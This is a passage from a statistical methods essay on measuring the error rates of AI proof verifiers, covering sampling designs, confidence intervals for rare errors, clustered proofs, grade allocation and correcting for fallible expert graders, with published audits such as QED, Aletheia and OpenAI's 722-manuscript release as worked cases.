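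A sample of only hard cases, such as claims on which the reviews disagree, can't give any of the population rates. For example, a verifier that accepts a claim only when every review accepts it will reject every claim with a split vote. Its false-rejection rate among those claims is therefore 100% and its false-acceptance rate is 0%, however accurate it is on other claims. Hard cases still help show what kinds of mistakes a verifier makes, and AdvancedMathBench, a proof benchmark, also uses uncertain cases. To measure population rates, the team must add a random sample of the easy cases, because weighting can't correct for a group that had no chance of selection.

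| Sample | False discovery rate | False-acceptance and false-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Yes | Yes, but possibly from very few claims |
| Stratified by verdict | Yes, directly from the accepted stratum | Yes, with weights |
| Stratified by vote count | Yes, with weights if accepted claims span several strata | Yes, with weights |
| Hard cases only | No | No |
| Accepted claims only | Yes | No |

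### A worked example with vote counts

Fang and colleagues describe an audit that follows most of this advice. Language models wrote solutions to 300 problems from university textbooks, and the verifier reviewed each solution eight times, accepting it only if all eight reviews did. The audit protocol calls for 600 of these solutions, 100 in each of six subjects. Within each subject, the target is 25 solutions from each of four strata, defined by the number of accepting votes: eight, seven, one to six, and zero. Solutions with seven votes have their own stratum because a single objection caused the verifier to reject them.

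The graders are mathematics PhDs or similarly qualified researchers in the subject. They see the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution divided into numbered steps. They don't see the model's name, the verifier's verdict or the vote split. One grader labels all 600 solutions, and a second independently labels 180 of them (30%), in the same proportions by subject and stratum. A third decides the label when the two disagree, or when either marks a solution as unjudgeable or labels it with low confidence.

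Fang and colleagues report 89.4% agreement between the two graders, with a kappa of 0.77. When both rejected a solution, they named the same step as the first error only 52.8% of the time. Only one grader read each of the other 420 solutions. At the same rate of disagreement, a second grader would have disputed about 45 of those labels. The third grader would have seen only the ones that the first grader had flagged as doubtful.

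These numbers may not be real results. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the caption of its results table reads like an unfinished template. It says the rates "should be reported as the weighted point estimate", which is an instruction to an author rather than a description of the table.

Some of the figures also don't fit together. For differential geometry, the table shows that the graders accepted 37.8% of solutions, and that 11.4% of the solutions the verifier accepted were wrong and 20.7% of those it rejected were valid. These figures imply that the verifier agreed with the graders on 81.6% of solutions, but the table gives 83.5%. The table also lists 42.3% of all solutions as having received eight accepting votes. In the paper's main comparison of five models, that share ranged from 13% to 44% across models and averaged 28%. The audit also drew on other experiments,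 but most of its solutions would have had to come from the strongest models to reach 42.3%.

The example is therefore useful only for its arithmetic. The following table applies the published shares to 1,000 solutions.

| Accepting votes | Verdict | Solutions | Share valid | Valid | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Accept | 423 | 91.3% | 386 | 37 |
| 7 | Reject | 78 | 68.4% | 53 | 25 |
| 1 to 6 | Reject | 181 | 22.1% | 40 | 141 |
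| 0 | Reject | 318 | 2.8% | 9 | 309 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 488 | 512 |

The verifier accepts 37 of the 512 flawed solutions, so its false-acceptance rate is 7.2%. It rejects 53 + 40 + 9 = 102 of the 488 valid ones, so its false-rejection rate is 20.9%. Of the 423 solutions it accepts, 37 are flawed, so its false discovery rate is 8.7%, which matches the overall figure that Fang and colleagues call the false-acceptance rate.

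This calculation counts a solution as flawed if the graders didn't accept it. In each stratum, about 1% of solutions fall into neither the "accepted" nor the "substantive error" category. Excluding them would lower the false-acceptance rate to 6.3%.

Pooling the 600 graded solutions without weights gives a very different result. Each stratum supplied 150 of them:

| Accepting votes | Graded | Valid | Flawed | Each one represents, per 1,000 |
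|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 150 | 137 | 13 | 2.82 |
| 7 | 150 | 103 | 47 | 0.52 |
| 1 to 6 | 150 | 33 | 117 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 150 | 4 | 146 | 2.12 |
| Total | 600 | 277 | 323 | |

The false-acceptance rate now appears to be 13 out of 323, or 4.0%, and the false-rejection rate 140 out of 277, or 50.5%. Solutions with seven votes account for 103 of the 140 false rejections. They make up a quarter of the sample but 7.8% of the population. Multiplying each row by its weight in the last column restores the first table, apart from rounding.

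A full analysis would weight each solution separately, because stratum sizes differ between subjects and the protocol also spreads the sample across models and experiments. Fang and colleagues therefore plan to keep every solution's probability of selection. Without those probabilities, a reader has to rely on the published stratum averages.

Stratifying by votes also lets researchers use the same grades to test other acceptance rules. If the verifier accepted any solution with at least seven votes, it would accept 62 flawed solutions and reject 49 valid ones, for a false-acceptance rate of 12% and a false-rejection rate of 10%. Compared with requiring unanimity, this would halve the false rejections and raise the false acceptances by about two thirds. Readers can't calculate the rates for a majority vote from the table, because it groups together all solutions with one to six votes. Publishing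 the vote count for each graded solution would solve this.

### When experts grade only the accepted proofs

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some AI agents write proofs for open research problems and others check them. Experts contributed 18 research projects. In the runs with GPT-5.5 as the verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. The experts who had contributed the problems reviewed those 17 and accepted all of them.

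An and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of 0 out of 17, but it is a false discovery rate because the denominator is the number of acceptances. The experts found no flawed proofs among those the verifier accepted, so the observed false-acceptance rate is also zero, as long as at least one of the 197 rejected candidates was flawed. With only 17 accepted proofs, the underlying false discovery rate could still be well above zero.

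The paper reports no expert grades for the 197 rejected candidates, so the false-rejection rate could be anything from 0% to 92%. It would be 92% only if all 197 were valid, which is very unlikely. But if even one in twenty were valid, the verifier would have rejected about 10 of 27 valid proofs, or 37%.

Some false rejections are likely, because the verifier checks more than the mathematics. For example, it tests whether the web address of each cited source works, and whether the prover has tagged the original steps and written them without phrases such as "clearly". Rejecting a valid proof for its form may be a sensible policy for a system that can try again, but it is still a false rejection.

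The 17 acceptances are also weaker evidence than acceptances of 17 unrelated proofs would be. An and colleagues list 13 runs in the mode that plans a proof before writing it, all for projects that succeeded. Ten of the 13 dealt with separate parts of one fluid dynamics project. If all ten count towards the 17, more than half of the acceptances concern related problems and come from the same expert. That expert also co-wrote the resulting paper with An. The grades may still be right, but the experts presumably knew that QED had passed the proofs, and they had an interest in its success.

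Restricting the count to GPT-5.5 also leaves out a run with Claude Opus 4.6. In the first round of that run, the system accepted a solution that covered only a degenerate case, because the problem's constraints were too weak. An and colleagues attributed this to the wording of the problem. A team that requires a proof to address the intended problem would have counted it as a false acceptance.

Experts' time was the main constraint on the project, but they would have had time to grade a small random sample of the rejected proofs. Adding 20 rejected proofs to the 17 accepted ones would have given them 37 to read, and hiding which were which would have made the review of the accepted proofs blind.

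Google DeepMind's study of the Erdős problems has the same gap on a larger scale, because nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's verifier held back. The graders judged 63 of the accepted answers technically correct. If 10 of the 488 were also technically correct, the false-rejection rate would be 10 out of 73, or 14%. If 49 were (about a tenth of the 488), the rate would be 49 out of 112, or 44%.

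Feng and colleagues list six problems (205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729) that other AI systems solved after Aletheia's run in December 2025. These problems were therefore within reach of AI at about that time, which hints that Aletheia missed something. But this doesn't show that the verifier made a mistake, because Aletheia may never have produced a valid answer to any of them. Grading a random 50 of the 488 would have tested the verifier directly and added about a quarter to the number of answers the graders had to read.

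The study's human graders made a second selection. Most members of the first team of graders were not experts in the relevant fields, and Feng and colleagues wanted them to narrow the pool quickly, even if their judgments were noisier. They cut the 212 accepted answers to 27, and only those went to the domain experts for careful checking. If the first team mistook a sound but unfamiliar argument for a flawed one, it probably remained among the 137 answers counted as flawed. Having domain experts regrade a random sample of the answers the first team discarded would show how often this happened.

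Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth considered a key deduction too loose. They couldn't settle the disagreement by debate, so the paper presents a solution from a different run. One replacement hardly affects a rate based on 200 answers, but routinely replacing disputed proofs with clearer ones would make a verifier look more accurate than it is, just as dropping ambiguous items does.

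### Errors found by whoever happened to look

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, and nobody drew a sample of them to grade. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later. A single sign error had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others used, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, and the changes ranged from repaired proofs to an updated citation.

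Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, which would be an excellent error rate for research mathematics. But 0.4% is only the share of manuscripts in which someone had found a fatal error and OpenAI had acted on it. This share depends on how many manuscripts are flawed, how many people have read closely and how many of the flaws those readers notice. Very different combinations lead to the same three discoveries, as these invented scenarios show:

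| | Few flawed, many read | Many flawed, few read |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed manuscripts | 1% (about 7) | 10% (about 72) |
| Manuscripts read closely | 50% | 5% |
| Flaws that close readers notice | 80% | 80% |
| Flawed manuscripts found | about 3 | about 3 |

Telling these scenarios apart requires knowing how many manuscripts people had read closely, and no published account gives this number. The accounts also disagree about who found the errors. OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If OpenAI had audited all 722 manuscripts with equal care, three would be a meaningful count, at least of the errors its audit could detect. If a few outside readers found them,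 the count provides very little evidence about the other manuscripts.

Readers also choose what to read, for reasons that may be related to whether a proof is correct. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts connected with his field and thought seven were relevant. Those 30 don't represent the other 692 in the release, and his count doesn't measure how many are correct. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. If badly written proofs are more often wrong and less often read, the known errors will understate the true error rate.

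Fame can have the opposite effect by attracting scrutiny. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Few of the 722 manuscripts will receive that much attention. People also tend to check related papers once someone finds an error, so discoveries come in clusters. The Begg–Greenes correction can't fix these problems because nobody recorded who read which papers or why.

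Waiting doesn't settle the matter either. Infobae's article of 29 November still mentions only three withdrawals, although it also cites a report that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose flaws invalidated their conclusions. A stable number of withdrawals could mean that few serious errors remain or that few people are still looking. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. The withdrawals don't contradict this informed guess, but they don't provide a percentage.

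A random sample could provide an error rate. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, and it is better to sample families than single manuscripts because one mistake can spread through a family. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If the same share applies to families, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 don't. A team could draw 20 families with a Lean proof and 40 without, and ask specialists to grade them all. Each graded family would then represent 7.8 families in the first group or 5.4 in the second. If a specialist couldn't follow a manuscript, the team would record it as unresolved and keep it in the sample. This may well happen, since Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

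Such a sample would measure how often the published results are wrong, but not how well OpenAI separated correct results from incorrect ones, because OpenAI chose which results to release. Of the results from some 4,000 problems, the company published only those it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A problem may be missing from the release because the model found no solution, because its result was wrong, or because the result was correct but too minor to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. To estimate a false-rejection rate, the experts would also need the model's attempted proofs and a record of why the company withheld each one.

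## How many claims to grade and what intervals to report

Even a well-chosen sample can be too small. In a simple random sample, the precision of the false-acceptance rate depends on how many flawed claims the experts grade, because valid claims don't enter the calculation. With n<sub>F</sub> flawed claims, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

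√[FAR × (1 − FAR) / n<sub>F</sub>].

In the following invented studies, the verifier accepts 10% of the flawed claims.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 1,000 | 200 |
| Flawed claims | 50 | 100 |
| Flawed claims accepted | 5 | 10 |
| Exact 95% interval | 3.3% to 21.8% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| Wilson 95% interval | 4.3% to 21.4% | 5.5% to 17.4% |

Study B graded a fifth as many claims but has narrower intervals. Similarly, the precision of the false-rejection rate depends on the number of valid claims, and the precision of the false discovery rate depends on the number of accepted claims.

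### Exact and Wilson intervals

Most textbooks teach the Wald interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which works badly when errors are rare. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often a nominal 95% Wald interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. With 591 observations it does so 94.5% of the time, but with 592 only 79.2% of the time. A sample with no errors always gives an interval from 0% to 0%, and at 592 observations a sample with one error gives an upper limit just below 0.5%. Both intervals miss the true rate, and about a fifth of samples of that size have one error or none.

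The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For x errors among n claims, the upper limit is the error rate at which x or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which x or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and usually more often, so it is somewhat wider than necessary.

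The Wilson interval is narrower. If p is the observed rate and z is 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, which at the 95% level adds two successes and two failures to the counts and applies the Wald formula. The Wilson interval is a good default for describing an error rate. The exact interval is safer for claiming that the rate is below some limit, because its coverage is never below the stated level.

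### When the experts find no errors

A verifier that accepts flawed claims at a true rate p will accept none of n independent flawed claims with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If it accepts none, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which addressed surgeons who report no complications.

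To show with 95% confidence that a verifier's false-acceptance rate is below 1%, experts need to grade at least 299 flawed claims, and the verifier must have accepted none of them. A verifier with a 1% false-acceptance rate would accept none of n flawed claims with probability 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is at most 0.05 when n is at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07. If 40% of the population is flawed, a random sample would need about 748 claims to include 299 flawed ones.

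The number of flawed claims required depends on the choice of interval. A two-sided 95% interval would require 368, because it leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit. A one-sided Wilson bound would require only 268, but a verifier with a true error rate of 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time instead of 5%.

A team can allow for a few errors if it grades more claims:

| Flawed claims accepted | To support a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
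|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The team should choose a row before grading starts. If it grades 299 flawed claims, finds that the verifier accepted one, and then continues to 473, the verifier gets two chances to pass.

Even a good verifier can easily fail the zero-error test. If its true rate of false acceptance is 0.5%, it would reject all 299 flawed claims only 22% of the time, and if the rate is 0.1%, it would do so 74% of the time. A team that expects a rate only slightly below its target therefore needs a much larger sample.

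Treating an observed error rate of zero as the true rate can also make later calculations badly wrong. *The First Positive* gives the example of a test for something that occurs in 1 case in 250,000. If the test has produced no false positives in 13,000 trials and the analyst takes the false-positive rate to be zero, every positive result appears to be correct. If the rate were instead 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results would be correct. Similarly, a verifier that accepts none of 299 flawed proofs could still have a false-acceptance rate of 1%. At that rate, if only 1% of claims are valid and the verifier rejects 20% of the valid ones, 55% of the claims it accepts would be wrong.

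Some statisticians object to relying on upper bounds at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious bounds can backfire in further calculations, and that analysts should combine the data with what they already know about the rate. It also warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 17 correct acceptances, for example, a uniform prior gives an expected false discovery rate of 5.3%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 2.8%. An informative prior makes sense for a team deciding whether to use a verifier, but readers of a published measurement may not share that prior. Reporting the counts and the bound lets readers apply their own.

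### Three audits with no wrong acceptances

Three published audits found no errors in the accepted proofs that experts read. For *TCSAlgBench*, one author read 10 accepted proofs, and experts working with An and colleagues read 17. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) reports an audit by International Mathematical Olympiad medallists that included 36.

| Audit | Accepted proofs judged correct | One-sided 95% upper bound on the false discovery rate | How the proofs were chosen |
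|---|---|---|---|
| *TCSAlgBench* | 10 of 10 | 26% | Not explained |
| An and colleagues | 17 of 17 | 16% | All acceptances in the GPT-5.5 runs |
| Hasan and colleagues | 36 of 36 | 8% | Equal numbers from three score levels |

Each bound assumes that the graded proofs are a simple random sample of all the accepted proofs it covers, and that errors in different proofs are independent. None of the three audits clearly meets both conditions.

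The ten proofs in *TCSAlgBench* all came from one model and one workflow. They all addressed challenges from a set of 61 with hand-checked statements, out of 398 in the benchmark. A badly worded statement could lead a verifier to accept a proof of the wrong thing, which is less likely in the checked set. The bound therefore doesn't extend to the other 337 challenges.

A bound of 26% also doesn't rule out a serious problem. When Opus 4.8 rescored the submissions from *TCSAlgBench*'s comparison of workflows, the number of challenges solved by the discussion workflow fell from 84 to 72, so at least 12 of the 84 (14%) depended on proofs that Opus rejected. Opus may have been too strict, but ten correct proofs can't rule out that it was right about all 12, because 14% is below the bound.

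An and colleagues had every acceptance reviewed, so their result describes those runs without sampling error. The 16% bound applies only to future acceptances, and only if the 17 proofs resemble a random sample of them.

Hasan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge on Olympiad problems. It gave each proof a score of 0, 5, 6 or 7, with 5 or more counting as solved. Medallists graded 50 of the proofs without seeing the scores: 14 with a score of 0 and 12 with each of the other scores. They passed all 36 proofs the judge had accepted and 2 of the 14 it had rejected. Whenever a medallist's score differed from the judge's, the judge's was lower.

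Sampling equal numbers from each score makes the 36 proofs unrepresentative unless the three scores are equally common among acceptances. The 8% bound still holds if scores of 5 and 6 each make up no more than a third of acceptances and proofs scored 7 are wrong no more often than those scored 5 or 6. Both conditions are plausible, but the bound also requires that proofs were chosen at random within each score, and Hasan and colleagues say only that the sample was stratified.

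The audit is less informative about the verifier's other errors because only 12 of the 50 proofs were flawed. If those 12 were a random sample of flawed proofs, the upper bound on the false-acceptance rate would be 22%. But the sample was stratified by score, so the verifier's log is a better basis for the estimate. The judge accepted about 52% of proofs from the shortest runs, and 2 of the 14 proofs it rejected in the audit were valid (14%, exact interval 1.8% to 42.8%). If the audit represents those runs, a false discovery rate of 8% corresponds to a false-acceptance rate of about 9%, or 13% if the share of valid proofs among the rejections is 42.8%.

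The same weighting raises the false-rejection rate from 5.3% to about 12%. Hasan and colleagues report a recall of 94.7%, which implies that the judge rejected 5.3% of valid proofs. The weighted rate is higher because rejections make up 28% of the audit but about 48% of the proofs from the shortest runs.

### Several proofs of one problem

Language models often make the same mistake each time they attempt a problem, and a judge that accepts a false shortcut in one proof will probably accept it in the next. So 16 flawed proofs of one problem provide much less evidence about how often the judge accepts flawed proofs than flawed proofs of 16 different problems.

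The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 if the verifier's mistakes on one proof say nothing about its mistakes on other proofs of the same problem. It is 1 if the verifier accepts either all or none of the flawed proofs of each problem. With m flawed proofs per problem, the variance of the estimated false-acceptance rate is larger than it would be for independent proofs by a factor of

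1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This factor is the design effect. Dividing the number of flawed proofs by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent proofs that would provide the same precision. For 600 flawed proofs and ρ = 0.3:

| Flawed proofs per problem | Problems | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1.0 | 600 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.9 | 316 |
| 16 | about 38 | 5.5 | 109 |

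Grading more proofs of the same 38 problems would hardly help, because the effective sample size would never exceed 38 / 0.3, or about 125, however many the experts graded.

If the verifier accepted none of the 600 proofs, the data would contain no information about ρ. Treating the proofs as independent would give an upper bound of 0.5%, and assuming ρ = 0.3 would give roughly 2.7%. The safest method is to count each problem once, which gives a bound of 7.6% for 38 randomly chosen problems with no wrong acceptances, whatever the value of ρ.

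This matters for the 17 acceptances that An and colleagues report, because many of them probably concern one fluid dynamics project. Four of their five successful projects used a version of GPT-5.5. If all 17 acceptances came from those four projects, and the verifier tends to be right or wrong about a whole project, the upper bound is 53% instead of 16%.

When the verifier has made some mistakes, the team can calculate the interval with a clustered bootstrap, which doesn't need an estimate of ρ. The team draws problems at random from its sample, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with. Each time it draws a problem, it includes all the graded proofs of that problem. It then recalculates the error rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the sample is stratified, the team draws problems separately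 within each stratum and keeps the sampling weights.

Suppose a sample has 40 problems with five flawed proofs each, and the verifier accepts all five proofs of four problems and none of the others. The false-acceptance rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. A Wilson interval that treats the proofs as independent runs from 6.6% to 14.9%, while the clustered bootstrap gives 2.5% to 20%.

The method needs a reasonable number of problems, including at least a few with errors. If no problem has an error, every repetition gives a rate of zero.

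What a bootstrap interval measures also depends on what is resampled. Hasan and colleagues compared their forecasts of model performance by keeping their 57 problems fixed and resampling the three attempts at each one. Such an interval shows how much the results might vary if the models tried the same problems again. It leaves out the variation between problems, so it would be too narrow for a claim about how a verifier performs on new ones.

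### Dividing the grades between strata

A stratified sample requires a decision about how many claims to grade in each stratum. Neyman allocation, the standard method, gives more grades to strata that are large or mixed. If stratum h contains N<sub>h</sub> claims, of which a share v<sub>h</sub> are valid, its share of the grades is proportional to

N<sub>h</sub> × √[v<sub>h</sub>(1 − v<sub>h</sub>)].

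For a fixed number of grades, this minimises the variance of the estimated base rate. It doesn't minimise the variance of the error rates.

The verifier from the earlier examples has a false-acceptance rate of 10% and a false-rejection rate of 20%. Given 10,000 claims, of which 500 are valid, it accepts 1,350 claims, of which 29.6% are valid, and rejects 8,650, of which 1.2% are valid. The formula gives 1,350 × 0.457 = 616 for the acceptances and 8,650 × 0.107 = 925 for the rejections. With 200 grades available, the experts should grade 80 acceptances and 120 rejections.

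To minimise the variance of the false-acceptance rate instead, the team would multiply the accepted stratum's figure by 1 − FAR and the rejected stratum's by FAR. For the false-rejection rate, it would multiply the accepted stratum's figure by FRR and the rejected stratum's by 1 − FRR. The table shows the approximate standard errors in percentage points.

| Best for estimating | Accepted claims graded | Rejected claims graded | Base rate | False discovery rate | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
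|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 80 | 120 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
| False-acceptance rate | 171 | 29 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
| False-rejection rate | 29 | 171 | 1.3 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 12.2 |

If only the false discovery rate matters, all 200 grades should go to accepted claims. None of these designs measures the false-rejection rate well.

All three designs estimate the false-acceptance rate precisely. A simple random sample of 200 would contain about 190 flawed claims, and an estimate from those alone would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The stratified designs have smaller standard errors because they also use the exact number of accepted claims from the verifier's log.

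Before allocating grades, the team has to estimate the share of valid claims in each stratum, usually from a pilot. A small pilot may find no valid claims among the rejections, and the formula would then assign that stratum no grades. Setting a minimum number of grades for every stratum prevents this.

### One grade or two

Suppose a team has 600 expert hours and each reading of a proof takes two hours, which allows 300 readings. The team can grade 300 proofs once, or grade fewer proofs twice and have a third expert settle disagreements. Assume that half the proofs are flawed, that each addresses a different problem, and that the verifier's true error rates are again 10% and 20%.

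If each expert independently mislabels 5% of valid proofs and 5% of flawed ones, two experts would agree on 90.5% of proofs, which is close to the raw agreement in the Open Proof Corpus. The other 9.5% would need a third reading, so double grading would take an average of 2.095 readings per proof, and the team could grade 143 proofs. After adjudication, about 0.7% of the labels would still be wrong.

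| | Single grading | Double grading with adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs graded | 300 | 143 |
| Proofs labelled flawed | 150 | about 72 |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 0.7% |
| Expected measured false-acceptance rate | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Standard error | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Typical total error | 4.5 points | 3.7 points |

With single grading, graders label about 7.5 valid proofs "flawed". The verifier correctly accepts 80% of these, but each acceptance counts as a false one, which raises the measured rate by 3.5 points on average. The last row combines that bias with the standard error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

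Double grading is the better choice here. With a much smaller budget, below about 270 hours, single grading would be better because the benefit of its larger sample outweighs its bias. Above that, more single grades keep reducing the standard error but leave the bias unchanged.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem for a team that wants to show a false-acceptance rate below 1%. Among 299 proofs that single graders labelled flawed, about 15 would be valid, and the verifier would accept about 12 of those. Even a verifier that never accepted a flawed proof would therefore almost certainly fail the zero-error test. Double grading with adjudication would take about 2,500 hours to produce 299 proofs labelled flawed, and about two of them would still be valid.

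## When the experts are sometimes wrong

Adjudication removes many of the experts' mistakes, but not all. The remaining wrong labels can make the measured error rates too high, as in the comparison of single and double grading, or too low, depending on which proofs the experts get wrong.

### What wrong labels do to the measured rates

Suppose experts grade 500 valid and 500 flawed proofs, and the verifier is wrong on 5% of each. Suppose also that the experts pass 10% of the flawed proofs and fail 2% of the valid ones. Two such experts working independently would agree on 89% of the proofs. The graders of the Open Proof Corpus agreed about as often, so this panel is not unusually careless.

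If the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's, multiplying the rates gives the expected counts. For example, the verifier accepts 475 of the valid proofs, and the experts pass 98% of those on average, or 465.5.

| True status | Verifier accepts, experts pass | Verifier accepts, experts fail | Verifier rejects, experts pass | Verifier rejects, experts fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 465.5 | 9.5 | 24.5 | 0.5 |
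| Flawed | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 427.5 |
| Total | 468 | 32 | 72 | 428 |

Both of the verifier's true error rates are 5%, but the team sees only the bottom row. The experts passed 468 + 72 = 540 proofs, and the verifier rejected 72 of them, so the apparent false-rejection rate is 72/540 = 13.3%. The experts failed 32 + 428 = 460 proofs, and the verifier accepted 32 of them, so the apparent false-acceptance rate is 32/460 = 7.0%.

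The false-rejection rate rises more because the verifier correctly rejected 47.5 flawed proofs that the experts passed. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes the same effect in medicine, where a study that treated a physician's diagnosis as correct overstated the errors of a computer's diagnosis.

The distortion is much larger when valid proofs are rare. With 50 valid proofs in 1,000, the same experts would pass 49 valid proofs and 95 flawed ones. The verifier would reject about 93 of those 144, for an apparent false-rejection rate of 64%. The apparent false-acceptance rate would be 5.1%, which is almost exactly right. A team can therefore measure the false-acceptance rate on a set of proofs that are nearly all flawed and the false-rejection rate on a set that are nearly all valid, an approach that Hui and Walter credit to Greenberg and Jekel. This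 works only if the verifier's error rates are the same on both sets.

Experts and verifiers can also overlook the same subtle gap. Suppose the experts still pass 50 of the 500 flawed proofs, but these now include all 25 that the verifier accepts. The bottom row becomes 490.5, 9.5, 49.5 and 450.5. The apparent false-acceptance rate falls to 9.5/460 = 2.1%, and the apparent false-rejection rate is 49.5/540 = 9.2%. The 9.5 apparent false acceptances are all valid proofs that the experts wrongly failed, and the 25 real false acceptances are counted as correct.

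### Correcting for known expert error rates

If the team knows how often its experts are wrong, it can undo the distortion. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a correction that assumes conditional independence, meaning that among proofs of the same true status, the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's. Write e<sub>F</sub> for the share of flawed proofs that the experts pass and e<sub>V</sub> for the share of valid proofs that they fail. In any group of n proofs of which the experts pass V, the estimated number of valid proofs is

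(V − e<sub>F</sub> × n) / (1 − e<sub>V</sub> − e<sub>F</sub>).

The team applies this correction once to all the proofs and once to the accepted ones. In the first example, this gives (540 − 100) / 0.88 = 500 valid proofs overall and (468 − 50) / 0.88 = 475 valid proofs among the 500 accepted. The verifier therefore accepted 25 of the 500 flawed proofs and rejected 25 of the 500 valid ones, an error rate of 5% for each group.

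The correction costs some precision. Choi and colleagues show that expert error multiplies the variance of the estimated base rate by about 1 / (1 − e<sub>V</sub> − e<sub>F</sub>)², which is 1.29 here. Errors in e<sub>F</sub> and e<sub>V</sub> themselves can matter more:

| Value the team uses for e<sub>F</sub> (true value 10%) | Corrected false-acceptance rate | Corrected false-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
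| 5% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 15% | 5.0% | −0.8% |

If the team estimated e<sub>F</sub> from 100 flawed proofs and the experts passed 10 of them, the exact 95% interval would run from 4.9% to 17.6%, which is wider than the range in this table. The team could reduce this uncertainty only by having the panel grade more proofs of known status, rather than more ordinary proofs.

Choi and colleagues suggest estimating the experts' error rates from an adjudicated calibration set. For proofs, the calibration set could come from three places:

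- **Planted errors.** The team inserts an error into a valid proof and mixes the result into the experts' ordinary work. The status is certain as long as the error really breaks the proof. But people tend to plant errors that are easier to spot than a model's own, which would make e<sub>F</sub> too low. Estimating e<sub>V</sub> also requires unaltered proofs that are known to be valid.
- **Proofs with published refutations.** These contain natural errors, but often ones that fooled readers for a while, so e<sub>F</sub> may be too high. Experts who remember the refutation would push it the other way.
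- **A slower second panel.** More experienced experts spend longer on a random sample of the first panel's proofs. This sample has the right mix of errors, but the second panel is expensive and may share the first panel's blind spots.

The correction can make the estimates worse when the experts and the verifier make the same mistakes. In the second example, it gives (490.5 − 50) / 0.88 = 500.6 valid proofs among 500 acceptances. Both estimated error rates are about −0.1%, so a verifier that is wrong 5% of the time appears to be perfect.

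Planted errors can help detect this, because the verifier can judge them too. If the experts and the verifier miss errors independently, at the rates above, about one of 200 planted errors would get past both. In the second example, about ten would.

A team that doubts independence can report a range instead. In the first example, the experts' error rates imply that they passed 50 flawed proofs and failed 10 valid ones. At most 10 of the 32 accepted proofs that the experts failed can be valid, so the verifier accepted at least 22 flawed proofs. At most 50 of the 468 proofs that both passed can be flawed, so it accepted at most 32 + 50 = 82. The false-acceptance rate is therefore between 22/500 and 82/500, or 4.4% and 16.4%. The same reasoning gives 0.1% to 11.9% in the second example. Both ranges include the true rate, but they are wide, and allowing for sampling error would widen them further.

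### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Statistical methods called latent-class models treat every checker as fallible and estimate all the error rates together. The name reflects that each item's true status, or class, is hidden. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for patient records. Their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

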